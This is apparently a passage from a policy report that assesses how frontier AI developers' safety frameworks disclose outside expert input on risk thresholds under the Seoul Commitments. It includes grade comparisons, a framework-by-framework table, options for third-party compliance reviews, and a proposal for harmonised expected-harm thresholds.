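The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories against the Seoul Commitments themselves in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It announced the results nine days after the February 2025 deadline. Anthropic did best with a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the agreement. The thresholds were vague even at the companies that did better.

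Six of the original signatories also had no framework in METR's index, so the F grades may mostly record missing documents. If so, four companies published something and still fell short. An overall letter grade doesn't show whether a company lost marks for failing to consult anyone. A signatory that set precise thresholds without outside input could outscore one that consulted widely but set vague thresholds.

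The Future of Life Institute grades company conduct more broadly. In July 2026 it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", which is evidence about commitment I. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. It also reports that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds. Advice on where to set a threshold matters less when a company has weakened or dropped its promise to pause there.

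Rankings can differ widely depending on which documents graders read. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### What companies report outside their frameworks

A company may describe its advisers in another document. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, developers can report to the OECD on how they manage AI risks. Amazon's report names outside testers but does not say what METR advised on the company's framework, so it fills none of the gaps about thresholds. Other signatories' reports are also worth checking to see whether the company connects a named adviser to a threshold or only to a test.

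Anthropic discloses more on its website than in its current policy. In its *voluntary commitments*, it says that feedback from external specialists helps make its identification of risks robust, and it lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. In its Transparency Hub, it says that outside experts help develop detailed threat models, particularly for the high-risk areas in its policy. Threat models feed into thresholds, so this work could have influenced one. But neither passage mentions thresholds, names the experts who worked on threat models or gives an example of their advice.

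### The frameworks graded on the five questions

The table below grades the first framework that each developer published or revised after the Seoul summit, and its newest if different. It also includes xAI's version from August 2025, which gave the most detail about advisers. "Partly" means the developer answered for only some advisers, or only in general or conditional terms.

The evidence for Magic comes from Stelling and colleagues. The company plans to take expert input when it develops tests for dangerous capabilities. Its board must also approve any change to the benchmarks it uses as warning signs, "with input from external security and AI safety advisers". Changing a benchmark alters how Magic measures a threshold, so the advisers' input counts as calibration. However, the rule applies to future changes and does not name the advisers.

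| Framework | Outside input? | Source named? | Step given? | Advice given? | Change given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Yes | Partly | Yes: hazards | No | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Partly | No | Yes: risk reports; wording of one threshold | Partly, in its log | Partly, in its log |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Partly, in its launch post | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Partly | Partly | Yes: hazards | No | No |
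| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Partly | No | Yes: framework reviews; model assessments | No | No |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes: hazards | No | No |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes: hazards; threat modelling | No | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes: hazards; threat modelling | No | No |
| Meta, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes: hazards; threat modelling; safeguard tests | No | No |
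| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes: hazards; governance; safeguards | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Partly: future work on thresholds | No | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Magic | Partly | No | Yes: tests; measurement of thresholds | No | No |
| Naver, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes: datasets and tests | No | No |
| Naver, 2026 | Partly | No | Yes: evaluations; "key" decisions | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes: general list of hazards | No | No |
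| xAI, draft, February 2025 | Not reported | – | – | – | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes: threat modelling; measurement of one threshold | No | Partly |
| xAI, June 2026 | Partly | No | Yes: risk assessment | No | No |

Only four entries connect outsiders directly to thresholds. Amazon and Magic describe work they intend to do. At xAI, outsiders helped write the questions behind a threshold, and at Anthropic they prompted a clearer definition. None of the four developers reports that an outsider advised it on how high or low a threshold should be.

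**Anthropic's version 3.4** gets "partly" for advice and change because Anthropic reported in its online log that readers had found the threshold for automated research unclear, and described the resulting change. No other company reported both for any threshold. A "no" would put Anthropic level with companies that reported nothing of the kind, but a "yes" would be too generous for one clarification in a policy with four thresholds. A stricter assessor could refuse to count the entry, because the log is separate from the policy's main text and the anonymous readers may not meaningfully be trusted actors.

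**xAI, August 2025.** The work on questions is classed as "measurement of one threshold" because the questions partly determine how strict the limit of 1 in 20 is. Some assessors would move it to "evaluations", because SecureBio helped to write a test and did not choose the limit. The grade of "partly" for change has weaker support, because readers can see the critical steps that the advisers helped to identify but cannot compare them with what xAI would have written alone. xAI also did not become more open to outsiders in every respect. Stelling and colleagues note that the February draft promised external testing of safeguards, while the August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

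### How to verify advice that a company has not disclosed

The easiest way to check a grade is to ask the advisers. Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI have named organisations that could say when they gave advice and whether it covered thresholds. Confidentiality agreements may prevent some advisers from saying more, and this method does not work for advisers a company has never named.

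For those, someone needs access to the company's records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that an independent party examine whether a company follows its own framework. An accounting firm, a law firm or a specialist evaluator could do the work, alone or together. The paper sets out three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
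|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
| Published result | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

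A minimalist review would be almost useless for commitment II, because the reviewer would mostly read the documents that left out the advice. A middle-level review could work, because the reviewer could compare drafts of a threshold from before and after a consultation, read the adviser's comments and interview the staff who handled them. The company could then publish the adviser's name, the step and the outcome.

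A reviewer who assesses compliance checks a company against its own promises, and most frameworks contain no firm promise to consult anyone about thresholds. The paper quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so Anthropic could consult nobody and still comply. The paper recommends replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation. For example, a company could promise to ask at least one outside specialist before changing any threshold and to keep a record of the reply. Alternatively, it could ask the reviewer to check it against the Seoul Commitments as well as its framework.

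Choosing the reviewer is also difficult. METR has the technical knowledge, but it advised Amazon, G42 and Google DeepMind, so at those companies it would be checking an account of its own work. SaferAI has the same problem at G42. Accounting firms are more independent and have experience with defence clients, which could help where officials gave classified advice, but they know little about frontier AI. Any reviewer that a company pays has a reason to please it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A review of consultations would need that protection too.

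Companies can reasonably worry about leaks. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one example, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. Checking a consultation carries less risk than most reviews, because the reviewer needs to see correspondence and drafts but doesn't need access to the model's weights or security systems.

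Two companies have already committed to outside checks. G42 promised annual external audits of compliance with its framework, and Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews in version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic's reviews would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, so they could establish whether a consultation took place but not whether the resulting threshold was sensible.

### When each company sets its own thresholds

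Even if every company kept perfect records of consultation, each could take good advice from different experts and end up with thresholds that nobody can compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how much companies' thresholds for cyberattacks already differ. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected from the model. The same model could reach OpenAI's "high" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's "critical" level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all.

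The paper proposes a common minimum, which companies could exceed, and a shared way of measuring it. For misuse, it converts each threshold into expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The model's total effect is the sum of these increases across all kinds of attack. The paper also adjusts for how a company releases the model, since weights that anyone can download may do more harm than a service with vetted users.

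An attack usually has several stages, and all must succeed. If there are three stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack works one time in eight. Outside experts who defend networks could be very useful here, because they can judge which stage stops most attackers today and how much a model would help attackers get past it. Asking them this is more precise than asking whether a draft threshold seems reasonable.

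The results depend heavily on the starting figures. One estimate puts the global cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a model increased cybercrime by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year on the first figure and $166 million on the second. A regulator with an annual limit of $1 billion would therefore reject the model if it used the first figure and accept it if it used the second. In the paper, the researchers prefer the larger figure because victims leave many losses unreported, but they describe it as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Their other inputs for cyberattacks are their own illustrative estimates, which they would like to replace with structured expert judgement and better data.

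Agreement is closer on automated AI research. The paper's limit there depends on whether a model has pushed AI progress well above its previous trend, not on expected harm. The paper finds that such a limit would cover the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the companies word them differently.

For biological weapons, the researchers concluded that the evidence is too limited to support any numerical minimum. Companies still have to set biological thresholds, and for now they must rely on expert judgement. Developers mention outside experts more often for this hazard than for any other, so it would be a good place to start publishing what those experts advised.
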